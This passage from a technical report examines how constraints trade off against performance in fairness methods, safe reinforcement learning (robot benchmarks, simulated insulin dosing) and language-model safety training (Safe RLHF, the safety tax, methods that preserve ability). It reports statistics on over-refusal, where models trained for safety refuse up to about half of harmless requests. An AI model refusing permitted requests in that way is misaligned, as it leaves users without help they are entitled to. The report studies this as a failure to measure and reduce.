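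When the probabilities are exact, group thresholds are optimal for demographic parity, and transforming the inputs can't add information. Any advantage of GFB must therefore come from imperfect learning, so it doesn't show that the true frontier is better than what thresholds can achieve (own reasoning).

GFB handles only yes-or-no decisions and two groups, and it doesn't yet cover equalized odds, so it is far from applying to the language models in Sakata and Fukuchi's motivating example. Adjustable thresholds also don't guarantee that the gap will stay within the permitted limit for new people. If a company tried ten settings and kept one because it looked fair on the test data, it would need fresh data for a safety test.

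### Measured fairness and true outcomes

Comparisons between methods also depend on details that a single fairness score doesn't show. Defrance and colleagues built a benchmark that tests ten methods under seven definitions of fairness, and lets the user choose how to define the groups and whether to judge scores or final decisions. If everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in the other scores 0.49, the average scores differ by only 0.02, but a model with a threshold of 0.5 accepts all of the first group and none of the second. The choice of groups can matter just as much. A model that accepts all black men and white women but no white men or black women has equal acceptance rates by race and by sex, if the four groups are the same size (both examples are this report's own).

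According to *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, the widely used data sets also have little variety, with images and language largely underrepresented. If many methods do well on similar census tables, that is limited evidence of how well they would work in other uses.

A more basic problem is that most experiments measure accuracy against labels that may be biased. Defrance and colleagues avoided this by using records of 856 students, each labeled with both a person's guess about how the student would do at school and the actual result. They trained models on the guesses, as a developer with biased records would have to, and measured accuracy and fairness against the actual results.

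Earlier benchmarks often found that fairer models were less accurate. Defrance and colleagues consider this unsurprising when the test labels are biased too, because removing bias from the predictions moves them away from those labels. Blum and Stangl's theorem shows that accuracy need not fall when it is measured against better labels, and records like these let researchers test that with real people's judgements. But the data set is small. Even if all 856 students served as test cases, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points (own arithmetic). Defrance and colleagues also acknowledge that the actual results probably contain some bias.

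Few data sets have two labels for each example, so for most of the experiments in this section, nobody can check whether the loss in performance would shrink, disappear or grow if measured against better labels. To find out, an employer could collect a second label for a sample of applicants, for example by having several trained assessors review their work without seeing their names.

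## Experiments with agents in simulation

Researchers could rarely check the labels in the last section's data sets against true outcomes. Simulators avoid this problem because researchers write the rules that determine every reward and cost.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most experiments report an agent's *return*, the total reward in an episode, and its total cost in the episode, which the researchers compare with a budget. An agent trained without the constraint serves as the reference. If its return is higher than the constrained agent's, the difference estimates how much reward is lost to the constraint, provided the constrained agent uses its budget. An agent whose cost stays far below the budget may be giving up more reward than the constraint requires.

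Researchers can measure cost in the finished policy or throughout training. The costs during training matter most for an agent that has to learn in the real world. A common measure of safety during training is the violation rate, the share of training episodes whose cost exceeds the budget.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a widely used set of such tasks, in 2019. In a typical task, a simulated robot with lidar has to reach a goal without entering marked areas, and each time step inside one adds to its cost. Recent experiments often use a newer suite, Safety-Gymnasium, with OmniSafe, a library that contains many of the training methods. Safety-Gymnasium's robots include a car, a racing car and a four-legged "ant", and its tasks include reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing objects.

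### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

The insulin experiment from the first section uses a medical simulator instead of a robot. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator as a substitute for animal trials in early testing of diabetes treatments. Thomas and colleagues used it to simulate one adult who eats three meals a day, with random sizes and times. Before each meal, the patient injects

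dose = (blood sugar − 108)/CF + carbohydrate/CR,

where 108 mg/dL is the target blood sugar, and CF and CR are two settings that have to suit the patient. With a blood sugar of 158, a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CF of 12.5 and a CR of 10, the dose is 10 units. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises it to 11.1 units (own arithmetic). In the simulator, a CR of about 10 is close to ideal for this patient, and 8.5 often causes dangerously low blood sugar.

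In the experiment, a physician knows only that CR should lie between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. Each day, the patient uses a pair of values chosen at random from these ranges. The learning algorithm then uses the records to pick one of 27 smaller pairs of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. The reward falls with the square of a reading's distance from the target of 108, and a reading below the target counts twice as much as one equally far above it. The constraint requires, with 95% confidence, that the total penalty for readings below 108 be no worse than under the original ranges.

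The standard algorithm picks the candidate with the highest estimated reward. The Seldonian algorithm does the same, but only among candidates that pass a safety test. Because there are few candidates, it tests them all on the same data and divides the 5% allowance for mistakes among the tests, instead of holding data back for a single test.

In 200 trials run by Thomas and colleagues, the standard algorithm often chose ranges that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward already penalised low blood sugar. With little data, it sometimes lowered the reward as well. A heavier penalty would not reliably have prevented this, because the penalty was part of the reward, which the algorithm was failing to improve.

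The Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common when it used a rough model of the patient to reduce the noise in its estimates. With no failures in 200 trials, its true failure rate for a given amount of data is probably below 1.5% (own arithmetic). Without the model, the algorithm sometimes made low blood sugar more common, but in well under 5% of trials.

The Seldonian algorithm also improved the treatment. It returned new ranges in some trials after one month of data and in every trial after about five months, and each change raised the reward. Until then, the patient stayed on the original ranges, so the guarantee's main drawback is the delay, which Thomas and colleagues consider minor. The standard algorithm needed about 75 days of data before it was safe in 95% of trials, and the Seldonian algorithm began to return new ranges frequently at about the same point.

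### When the two goals conflict

Under the original ranges, the patient's blood sugar was at or below 70 mg/dL for 1.02% of the time, or about 15 minutes a day. The Seldonian algorithm always reduced that time. But time with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not limit, went up under both algorithms.

Thomas and colleagues therefore ran the experiment again with a limit on the time spent above 180 mg/dL instead. Each of the 27 candidates either broke this limit or lowered the reward, and the Seldonian algorithm returned No Solution Found in all 32 trials. The standard algorithm still increased the time with high blood sugar, even with a year of data, because its reward had not changed. Thomas and colleagues call the Seldonian result ideal. But the safety test doesn't check whether the reward improves, so the algorithm could in principle have returned a candidate that met the limit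 with a lower reward. It may therefore have found no solution partly because it had too little data to confirm that any candidate met the limit (own reasoning).

Whether reducing low blood sugar conflicts with reducing high blood sugar depends on the patient's original ranges for CR and CF. With worse original ranges, 20 to 30 for CR and 5 to 10 for CF, the algorithm reduced both low and high blood sugar. These ranges were far from the Pareto frontier, so both could improve. The first ranges were close enough to the frontier that reducing one problem increased the other.

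The algorithm also needed more data when the constraint counted only the time at or below 70 mg/dL than it did with the original measure. Thomas and colleagues think this is because the original measure uses every reading below 108, while most days contain few readings below 70.

They repeated the experiments on all ten adults in the simulator, with 32 trials for each patient and constraint. The Seldonian algorithm's failure rate stayed well below 5%. Under the limit on high blood sugar, it typically returned nothing for eight of the ten, since no candidate could raise the reward within the limit. A requirement that is easy to meet for one patient can therefore rule out any improvement for another.

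### One task, very different losses

In robot benchmarks, the measured performance loss depends heavily on the method. Sootla and colleagues compared several methods with their own, Sauté, which gives the policy its remaining safety budget as an input. In the Car Goal task, a simulated car has to reach a goal next to an unsafe area. The table shows results from training, and its last column gives the safety cost that 10% of episodes reach or exceed.

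| Method | Task score | Mean cost | 90th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 |
| Multiplier with PID control | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 |
| Limit on the average of the worst episodes | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 |

Sauté removed 99% of the cost and lowered the score by 5%. The next three methods in the table kept almost all of the score and most of the cost. But Sootla and colleagues had set the budget at the unconstrained agent's average cost. These three methods limit only the average, so their constraint was already met before training and they had almost nothing to correct. Their results don't show how much score they would lose under a tighter limit.

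Sauté limits the safety cost of every episode, and the unconstrained agent far exceeded that limit in many episodes. Even so, Sauté used only about 1% of its budget on average. The car could apparently avoid the unsafe area on most trips without scoring lower. Sootla and colleagues report that most of Sauté's episodes scored as well as those of the multiplier method, but that a few episodes in which the policy prioritized safety over the task lowered the average.

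The comparison was also uneven because Sootla and colleagues searched for good training settings for Sauté in this environment but ran the unconstrained agent, the ordinary multiplier and Constrained Policy Optimization with default settings. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.45 for both Sauté and the unconstrained agent, so a drop of 0.15 is small. With a different robot in the same task, the limit on the worst episodes kept the full score (2.90, against 2.89 without a constraint) and reduced the mean cost from 16.18 to 0.93, while Sauté scored 2.77 with a mean cost of 0.19. Neither method is clearly better there, and the choice depends on how much the remaining cost matters to the developer.

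In another task from Sootla and colleagues, the agent balances a double pendulum, and the task is designed so that balancing well uses up the safety budget. When they removed the remaining budget from the policy's inputs, the policy became overcautious, leaving much of the budget unused and balancing the pendulum considerably worse. Removing the input made little difference in a second pendulum task, where every episode began from nearly the same position, because the remaining budget at each moment was nearly the same in every episode.

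Sootla and colleagues also varied the fixed penalty that replaces the reward once the budget runs out. The mean score was 72 with a penalty of 10, 84 with 1,000 and 76 with 100,000, while at least 95% of episodes stayed within the budget at all three values. Very large penalties also produced more episodes with unusually bad results, which they attribute to numerical problems. A developer who sets a very large penalty as a precaution may therefore lose performance without gaining safety.

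In one of their experiments, policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 adapted to particular test budgets about as well as policies trained for those budgets. This could make trade-offs easier to measure, because a developer could trace performance across a range of budgets without training a new agent for each.

### Fewer violations, but how much reward?

The PID rule described earlier uses control engineering to reduce oscillation in the multiplier during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a newer control technique, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which continually estimates the disturbances affecting the cost and adjusts the multiplier to compensate. The method also tightens the cost limit gradually, starting from the agent's initial cost, instead of enforcing the full limit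 at once.

The method's largest reported reduction in violations is 74%, which matches a single run in a test of different settings, where the violation rate was 20% with ADRC and 79% with PID (own arithmetic). In the main results for the same task and training algorithm, averaged over five runs, the rate fell from 72% to 47%, a reduction of about a third. The results also depend on tuning. Raising one of ADRC's settings from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate from 20% to 70%, though that was still below PID's rate.

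The paper also reports rewards for two tasks in which a simulated body has to move under a speed limit. PPO and TRPO are two standard policy-gradient algorithms. Each cell gives the result with PID first and ADRC second. I calculated the changes in reward.

| Task and algorithm | Episodes over budget | Mean cost | Reward | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 40.3%, 17.4% | 23.9, 17.4 | 1,366, 1,156 | −15% |
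| Hopper, TRPO | 39.3%, 0.9% | 24.4, 12.0 | 1,448, 1,081 | −25% |
| Swimmer, PPO | 28.3%, 7.0% | 23.6, 18.3 | 32.5, 29.1 | −11% |
| Swimmer, TRPO | 35.4%, 11.3% | 22.5, 20.8 | 27.7, 35.7 | +29% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the rewards as comparable or strong, which is hard to reconcile with a 25% drop. In the last row, ADRC improved both measures, so the PID agent was not on the frontier.

The drop in the second row doesn't show how much reward the limit takes away. The budget appears to be 25, judging from the costs reported for other tasks. If so, the PID agent kept its average cost within the budget, and the ADRC agent used only half of it. A fairer test would give the PID agent a budget of 12 and compare the rewards (own reasoning). If PID also earned about 1,080, ADRC would only be at a more cautious point on the same curve of reward against cost, but if PID earned less, ADRC would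 be the better method.

The evidence has other weaknesses. With two of the four training algorithms, ADRC broke the limit more often than an ordinary multiplier in the task where a racing car presses buttons. Some of the main table's results for the car pushing an object reappear in the supplement as results for the car reaching a goal, sometimes with the PID and ordinary multiplier labels swapped. The PPO figures do agree between the tables, and in four tasks they show violation rates of 53% to 85% with PID and 21% to 50% with ADRC. ADRC is clearly better here, but an agent that breaks the limit in a fifth of its training episodes is still far from safe enough to learn among people.

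PID doesn't always beat the ordinary multiplier either. In two of those four tasks, it had the higher violation rate. This supports the claim in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) that PID often fails to improve on the ordinary method in practice.

That work mainly aims to prevent violations at individual moments, which a limit on total cost still allows. It gives each state its own multiplier, because a single multiplier penalises every state equally and tends to make an agent too cautious where danger is low and not cautious enough where it is high. As there are infinitely many states, a neural network has to predict the multipliers, which makes training even less stable. An error in one state spreads to similar ones, so the network may penalise safe states near a hazard. To stabilise training, the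 method adds the squared term of the augmented Lagrangian and trains the network towards calculated target values. In the experiments, it did better than existing methods on both safety and return.

### Many constraints at once

Most benchmarks have only one constraint, but a real robot may have to limit its speed, its energy use and its distance from people at once. Choosing fixed penalty coefficients by trial and error quickly becomes impractical as constraints are added. If a developer tries seven values for each coefficient, one constraint takes 7 training runs, two take 49 and three take 343. If two of the seven values work for each constraint and the constraints don't affect one another, the share of runs that meet every limit falls from 29% to 8% to 2% (own arithmetic).

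Real constraints usually affect one another. If a delivery robot keeps going over its energy budget and the developer raises the coefficient on energy use, the robot may start taking shorter routes that pass closer to people. The developer then has to raise the coefficient on distance too, which may push energy use back up. With more constraints, it also becomes harder to tell whether a search failed because the limits are incompatible or because the right combination of coefficients lies between the values tried.

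Multipliers that adjust during training avoid the grid, but each still has a step size to tune, and methods such as PID and ADRC add more settings. Sauté would need one extra input for each constraint. Sootla and colleagues have not tested it with several constraints and expect that combining the constraints into one modified reward could be difficult.

### What the simulators leave out

The cost in a simulator can be a poor measure of harm. In the Car Goal task, the cost counts the time steps a car spends in the unsafe area. A car that speeds through the area therefore has a lower cost than one that crosses slowly, although it would do more harm to a person standing there (own example). Thomas and colleagues note that whoever sets up a treatment must still decide what counts as harm, for example whether a slight increase in mildly low blood sugar is acceptable in return for much less high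 blood sugar.

A simulator can also omit a hazard. The insulin simulations did not include physical activity, which can have a large effect on blood sugar, so a policy that passed a safety test in them might still be dangerous for someone who exercises after lunch. Thomas and colleagues also held the patient's background insulin constant, and their formula ignored insulin still active from earlier injections, which a modern dose calculator would take into account. They suggest a more accurate model of the delay before an insulin pump detects a change in blood sugar. They present the experiment as a proof of principle and recommend more realistic simulations before any clinical use.

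Benchmark designers also tend to make sure that the constraint can be met. Many Safety Gym tasks place the unsafe area at random, which can create problems that no policy can solve, so Sootla and colleagues kept it in a fixed place. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but a high success rate then gives little evidence of what happens when a real limit is impossible to meet.

Finally, the comparisons tend to leave out the harm done while collecting data. In the insulin experiment, the patient spent months on random settings from a range that included dangerous ones. The algorithm needed this variation because it can't learn about other settings from records of only one. Part of the improvement it found therefore came from no longer trying bad settings, and a physician who had chosen a CR of 10 from the start would have achieved most of the benefit without the experiment (own reasoning).

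## Experiments with language models

Developers have to learn measures of a chatbot's helpfulness and harmfulness from people's judgements, because neither has a formula, as the rewards and costs in a simulator do. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If a single score covers both helpfulness and harm, the people comparing answers decide case by case how much harm to accept for more helpfulness, and nobody sets a constraint level.

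### Helpfulness within a limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers also labelled each answer, marking it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The workers agreed more often on the separate questions (69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety) than on a single overall preference (62%).

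The researchers then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and safety labels. The cost model learns to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. Helpfulness is the primary objective, and the original constraint was that no answer may have a cost above zero. Because training can't guarantee this for every possible answer, Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

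maximise E[R(x, y)], subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0.

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, R and C are the two learned scores, and d is a margin that the developer chooses. A Lagrange multiplier, updated during training as described earlier, enforces the limit. Because the limit applies to the average score, a refusal that scores −5 can offset a harmful answer that scores 5 (illustrative numbers). A larger d makes harmful answers rarer but doesn't rule them out.

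The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model with 7 billion parameters, and ran for three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. According to human labellers, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also found the final model more helpful, and the ratings imply that they would prefer its answer to Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness (own arithmetic). Alpaca-7B was therefore far from the Pareto frontier, so this improvement doesn't show how much helpfulness a developer would have to give up there.

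Dai and colleagues also compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalty coefficients between 0.01 and 100. Coefficients of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, and coefficients of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too much. Coefficients of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the multiplier did, as judged by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. As with Ramirez and colleagues' sweep, a finer search might have found a better coefficient.

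### A confidence bound on a learned score

Safe RLHF has no check that the finished model meets the limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added the Seldonian safety test. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ.

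The level τ is the highest average cost allowed. K sets the safety margin. It combines 4 times a term for the small batch of prompts in each training step with 2 times a term for the held-out prompts. The trained model then takes the safety test on the held-out prompts.

The researchers trained three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with HC-RLHF and compared them with versions trained with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. For one of the larger models, Llama3.2-3B, GPT-4 compared the two versions' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and more harmless in 46 and less harmless in 29. The lead in helpfulness is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead in harmlessness is borderline (own calculation). If the lead is real, Safe RLHF training failed to find a better model that its looser safety limit allowed.

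Chittepu and colleagues measured the failure rate only on the smallest model. They repeated the training 30 times, each time on 1,000 resampled prompts, and allowed a 10% chance of returning a model that breaks the limit. Every candidate passed the safety test and none broke the limit. If the runs had been independent, this would put the true failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, barely enough to support the 10% claim (own arithmetic).

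The limit in that test, τ = 0, may also have been easy to meet. The researchers tried five limits with Llama3.2-3B, once each. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

Both methods limit a learned score rather than harm itself. The cost models that Dai and colleagues trained correctly classified 85% to 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe. If a cost model overlooks some kind of harm, a safety test with more prompts will measure the score more precisely but still miss that harm (own reasoning).

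In HC-RLHF, even the meaning of the level is unclear. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on which of two answers is more harmful, and left out the terms that tie a score of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Adding 5 to every score would fit those comparisons equally well, but could make a language model that had passed the safety test fail it (own reasoning). A developer could avoid both problems by having people label a held-out sample of answers and applying the safety test to their labels. If they labeled 2% of 900 answers harmful, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3% (own arithmetic).

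Later methods change the form of the constraint or when it applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just their average. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem using supervised learning. LARA leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model generates an answer.

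### The safety tax

Researchers have mostly studied how safety training affects a model's general ability without setting a constraint level. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the *safety tax* on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, to include skills such as writing code and following a conversation. It also defines the loss as inevitable, though experiments are needed to determine whether it is.

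Unlike the price of a constraint, the safety tax compares two particular models, and either may be far from the best available.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the tax in *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out long intermediate steps before they answer. They further trained their main model, the 32-billion-parameter s1.1-32B, on 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. The DirectRefusal examples follow each harmful question with the same short thought and a refusal, while the SafeChain examples contain long reasoning about the request.

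They tested ability on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA). To measure harm, they asked the models 1,000 harmful questions and had a moderation model judge the answers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
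| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

SafeChain halved the share of harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, which left the model worse at these tests than before its reasoning training. That drop is far too large to be due to chance. The SafeChain figures are less certain, since AIME24 has only 30 problems and the model solved three fewer of them (own arithmetic). Earlier research had found that SafeChain improved reasoning on some tests.

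The same safety data, SafeChain, affected other models differently. For a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, it lowered GPQA accuracy by 1.0 point and the share of harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. For LIMO32B, it lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, but the share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%, so the model lost ability without becoming safer.

Huang and colleagues noticed that a larger DeepSeek-R1 model had written the SafeChain examples. They suggested that safety data reduce a model's ability less when they resemble text the model would write itself. The smaller DeepSeek model's safety also improved less than s1.1-32B's, so this comparison alone is weak evidence for their suggestion.

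### Training on the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the one above. Before training the model, they had it restate each safety example in its own words. They kept the original text if the restatement was rambling or included comments about the task. They then trained the model on either the original or the restated examples, using three safety data sets. Before this training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

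| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, restated text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, restated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Restating the examples avoided 77% of the loss in reasoning with DirectRefusal and 58% with R1-ACT, but only 20% with STAR-1. The model still lost 9 to 16 points in all three cases (own calculation).

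In another experiment, Xie and colleagues used 600 DirectRefusal examples and varied how many of them were restatements. Accuracy was 29.0% with no restatements and 66.4% when all 600 examples were restatements. The number of examples stayed the same, so the text must have caused the difference, but it is less clear what about the text mattered. Restating also replaces DirectRefusal's single fixed thought with varied ones, so repetition may have caused some of the accuracy loss that the researchers attribute to unfamiliar wording (own reasoning).

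One experiment showed no safety tax. It used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of changing all the model's weights. After training on the restated examples, the model gave 98.7% safe answers and scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting score. This is a single result on a small model, but it counts against the claim that the tax is inevitable. The comparison with the original examples is less useful, because QLoRA training on them apparently hardly changed the model. Its scores on all three sets of harmful prompts stayed exactly the same.

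Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that fixed examples cause a loss even when the model wrote them itself. Training on a fixed example adjusts every word of the answer equally, but a model mostly settles whether to comply or refuse within the first few words. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt in its current state.
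2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same answer with an extra instruction, which tells it to refuse if the prompt is harmful and to help if it is harmless.
3. At each word, training moves the model's probabilities for the next word towards those of the copy.

Almost nothing changes where the model and the copy already agree. For harmful prompts, the researchers chose, from 30 candidates, the instruction that most often turned the copy's unsafe answers into safe ones.

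The experiments tested the method on five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The baselines included ThinkSafe, which trains a model on fixed refusals that it wrote, and training on SafeChain. All methods used the same source of prompts. The table gives averages over the five models (calculated for this report).

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
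| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

The largest gain Fu and colleagues report is 8.85 points over ThinkSafe, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The gain is in a safety score that combines harmful answers with refusals of harmless prompts. That model's reasoning score was also 3.3 points higher than with ThinkSafe.

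The average loss in reasoning is only 0.4 points, but Qwen3-8B's reasoning score rose by 2.5 points after safety training. The whole rise came from two programming tests, while its scores on all three mathematics and science tests fell slightly. SafeChain training also raised one of those programming scores by about ten points. Safety training is unlikely to teach programming, so the change may reflect how the model formats its code (own reasoning).

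The safety gains also depend on the type of attack. When an attacker forced the model to begin its answer with compliant words, on-policy training did better than ThinkSafe on all five models. When an attacker rewrote its prompt after each failure, ThinkSafe did better on three of the five.

### Making ability the constraint

Safe RLHF sets a limit on harm and accepts whatever helpfulness results. A developer who already has a capable model may prefer to limit the loss of ability instead and make the model as safe as possible within that limit. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) formulates the problem this way, with safety as the primary objective and the constraint that general ability may fall by at most a small amount ε.

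A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, W. The researchers run the original model on ordinary text and collect a layer's inputs in a matrix K, so the layer's outputs are WK. If safety training changes the weights by Δ, the new outputs are WK + ΔK. These equal the old outputs if ΔK = 0, that is, if Δ lies in the *null space* of K. Before each update, their method therefore removes the part of the safety gradient that would change the layer's outputs on the ordinary text.

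For example, suppose a layer has two weights and ordinary text uses only the first. If the safety gradient is (3, 4), the method changes it to (0, 4). The layer's output on ordinary text stays the same, and for a small step the safety objective still improves at 64% of the original rate (own example and arithmetic).

In a real model, varied text uses almost every direction to some extent, so an exact null space would leave little room for training. Niu and colleagues therefore also include in the null space directions that ordinary text uses very little. When they raised the number of texts used to compute K from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its ability but became less safe. Choosing the texts and the cut-off therefore still involves a trade-off between ability and safety. The method also can't protect a skill that the texts don't exercise.

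On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, and none of seven ability scores fell by more than 0.04 points. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the share fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, but an instruction-following score fell by 2.9 points, slightly more than the maximum drop of 2.67 the researchers state. BFPO, a competing method that trains on both safety and general data, preserved ability about as well, but 11.3% of harmful requests still succeeded on Qwen and 4.2% on Llama.

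In the same comparison, Safe RLHF made Llama3-8B-Instruct less safe, raising its HarmBench rate from 7.5% to 41.3%, and cut its accuracy on school mathematics from 75.4% to 51.7%. The result with Alpaca-7B was the opposite, and the starting model may explain part of the difference. Llama was already much safer than Alpaca, so it may have met the limit on average cost before training began. Safe RLHF could then have increased the reward and let harm rise until the average cost reached the limit (own reasoning). This doesn't explain the loss of accuracy in mathematics.

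Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply a similar idea to gradients. At regular intervals during training, they compute the gradients of the loss on several small sets of general tasks. They then remove the part of each safety update that points along any of these gradients. To first order, meaning as long as the losses are linear near the current weights, the remaining update doesn't affect the general tasks.

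But the loss on general tasks can still rise, because losses are curved. Suppose the loss on a general task is x + y² and both weights, x and y, start at zero. The gradient there is (1, 0), so the method allows any change in y. Raising y by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss, but ten such steps add 1 in total (own example). Recomputing the gradients more often limits this increase, but only for the tasks in the sample. Sun and colleagues therefore don't claim an overall guarantee, and point out that poor data and badly calibrated refusals can also reduce ability.

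Adding the method to a standard sequence of fine-tuning and preference training raised the average performance gain from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. This average covers safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness, so it can rise even if some general abilities decline.

*SAVeR²* tries to avoid losing performance through its choice of data and rewards. It first trains the model to reason about safety, then selects prompts of moderate difficulty and applies reinforcement learning with several verifiable rewards.

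### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so researchers also measure *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. A common test, XSTest, uses harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer (own example). The table combines several results from Xie and colleagues for s1.1-7B trained on the original safety examples. The harmful answers in the table respond to the same kind of questions that Huang and colleagues used.

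| Safety data | Reasoning | Harmful answers | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 55.1% | 0% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 1.2% | 50.2% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 17.1% | 50.8% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 40.0% | 18.8% |

Each of the three data sets is best on one measure, so a developer who looked at only one column could pick any of them, depending on the column.

R1-ACT's refusal rate is probably low because its examples include harmless requests and teach the model to state whether a request is harmful before deciding how to respond. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on only ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful requests, it learned to refuse but not to tell which requests it should refuse, and it refused 56.2% of the harmless questions.

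The wording of a requirement can also affect how much it reduces helpfulness. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A rule against answering questions about toxic gases forces the model to refuse, while a limit on the harm an answer could do would let it name the products and warn against combining them. Refusing would also satisfy the limit, so the highest helpfulness the model can reach under the limit is at least as high as under the rule (own example and reasoning). However, the harm an answer could do is harder to measure than its topic, so measurement errors may let more harmful answers through.

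### Comparing results between studies

The size of a safety tax depends heavily on how researchers run the tests. Xie and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.2% on MATH500 before any safety training. Niu and colleagues report 74.8% for the same model on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH500 comes. The difference of about 56 points is larger than any safety tax in this section. It probably comes from details such as the prompt, the limit on answer length and how the software reads the final answer. Score drops from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

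Measures of harm also differ. With R1-ACT, s1.1-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the prompts in three safety tests but to 40.0% in a fourth. The fourth test's questions come from BeaverTails, a collection that Huang and colleagues also used. One asks for a Spanish swear word, a request most people would consider much less serious than one for help with a violent crime.

Even within one study, methods can reach different levels of safety. When Xie and colleagues restated the DirectRefusal examples, reasoning improved by 30.2 points, but the share of safe answers fell by 3.2 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a weaker safety requirement. Cruz and Hardt found the same problem in comparisons of fairness methods.

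## Evidence from systems in use

Organisations that deploy models have to meet real budgets, laws and safety rules, so their records show which limits people set in practice and what they are willing to give up to meet them. In an experiment, the researchers choose the constraint level, and nobody gets hurt if a model breaks it. But deployment records are weaker evidence of how much performance a limit takes away, because an organisation normally deploys only one version of a model, while an experimenter can train the same model with and without the constraint. Companies also choose which of their results to publish.

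### Public programmes with a fixed number of places

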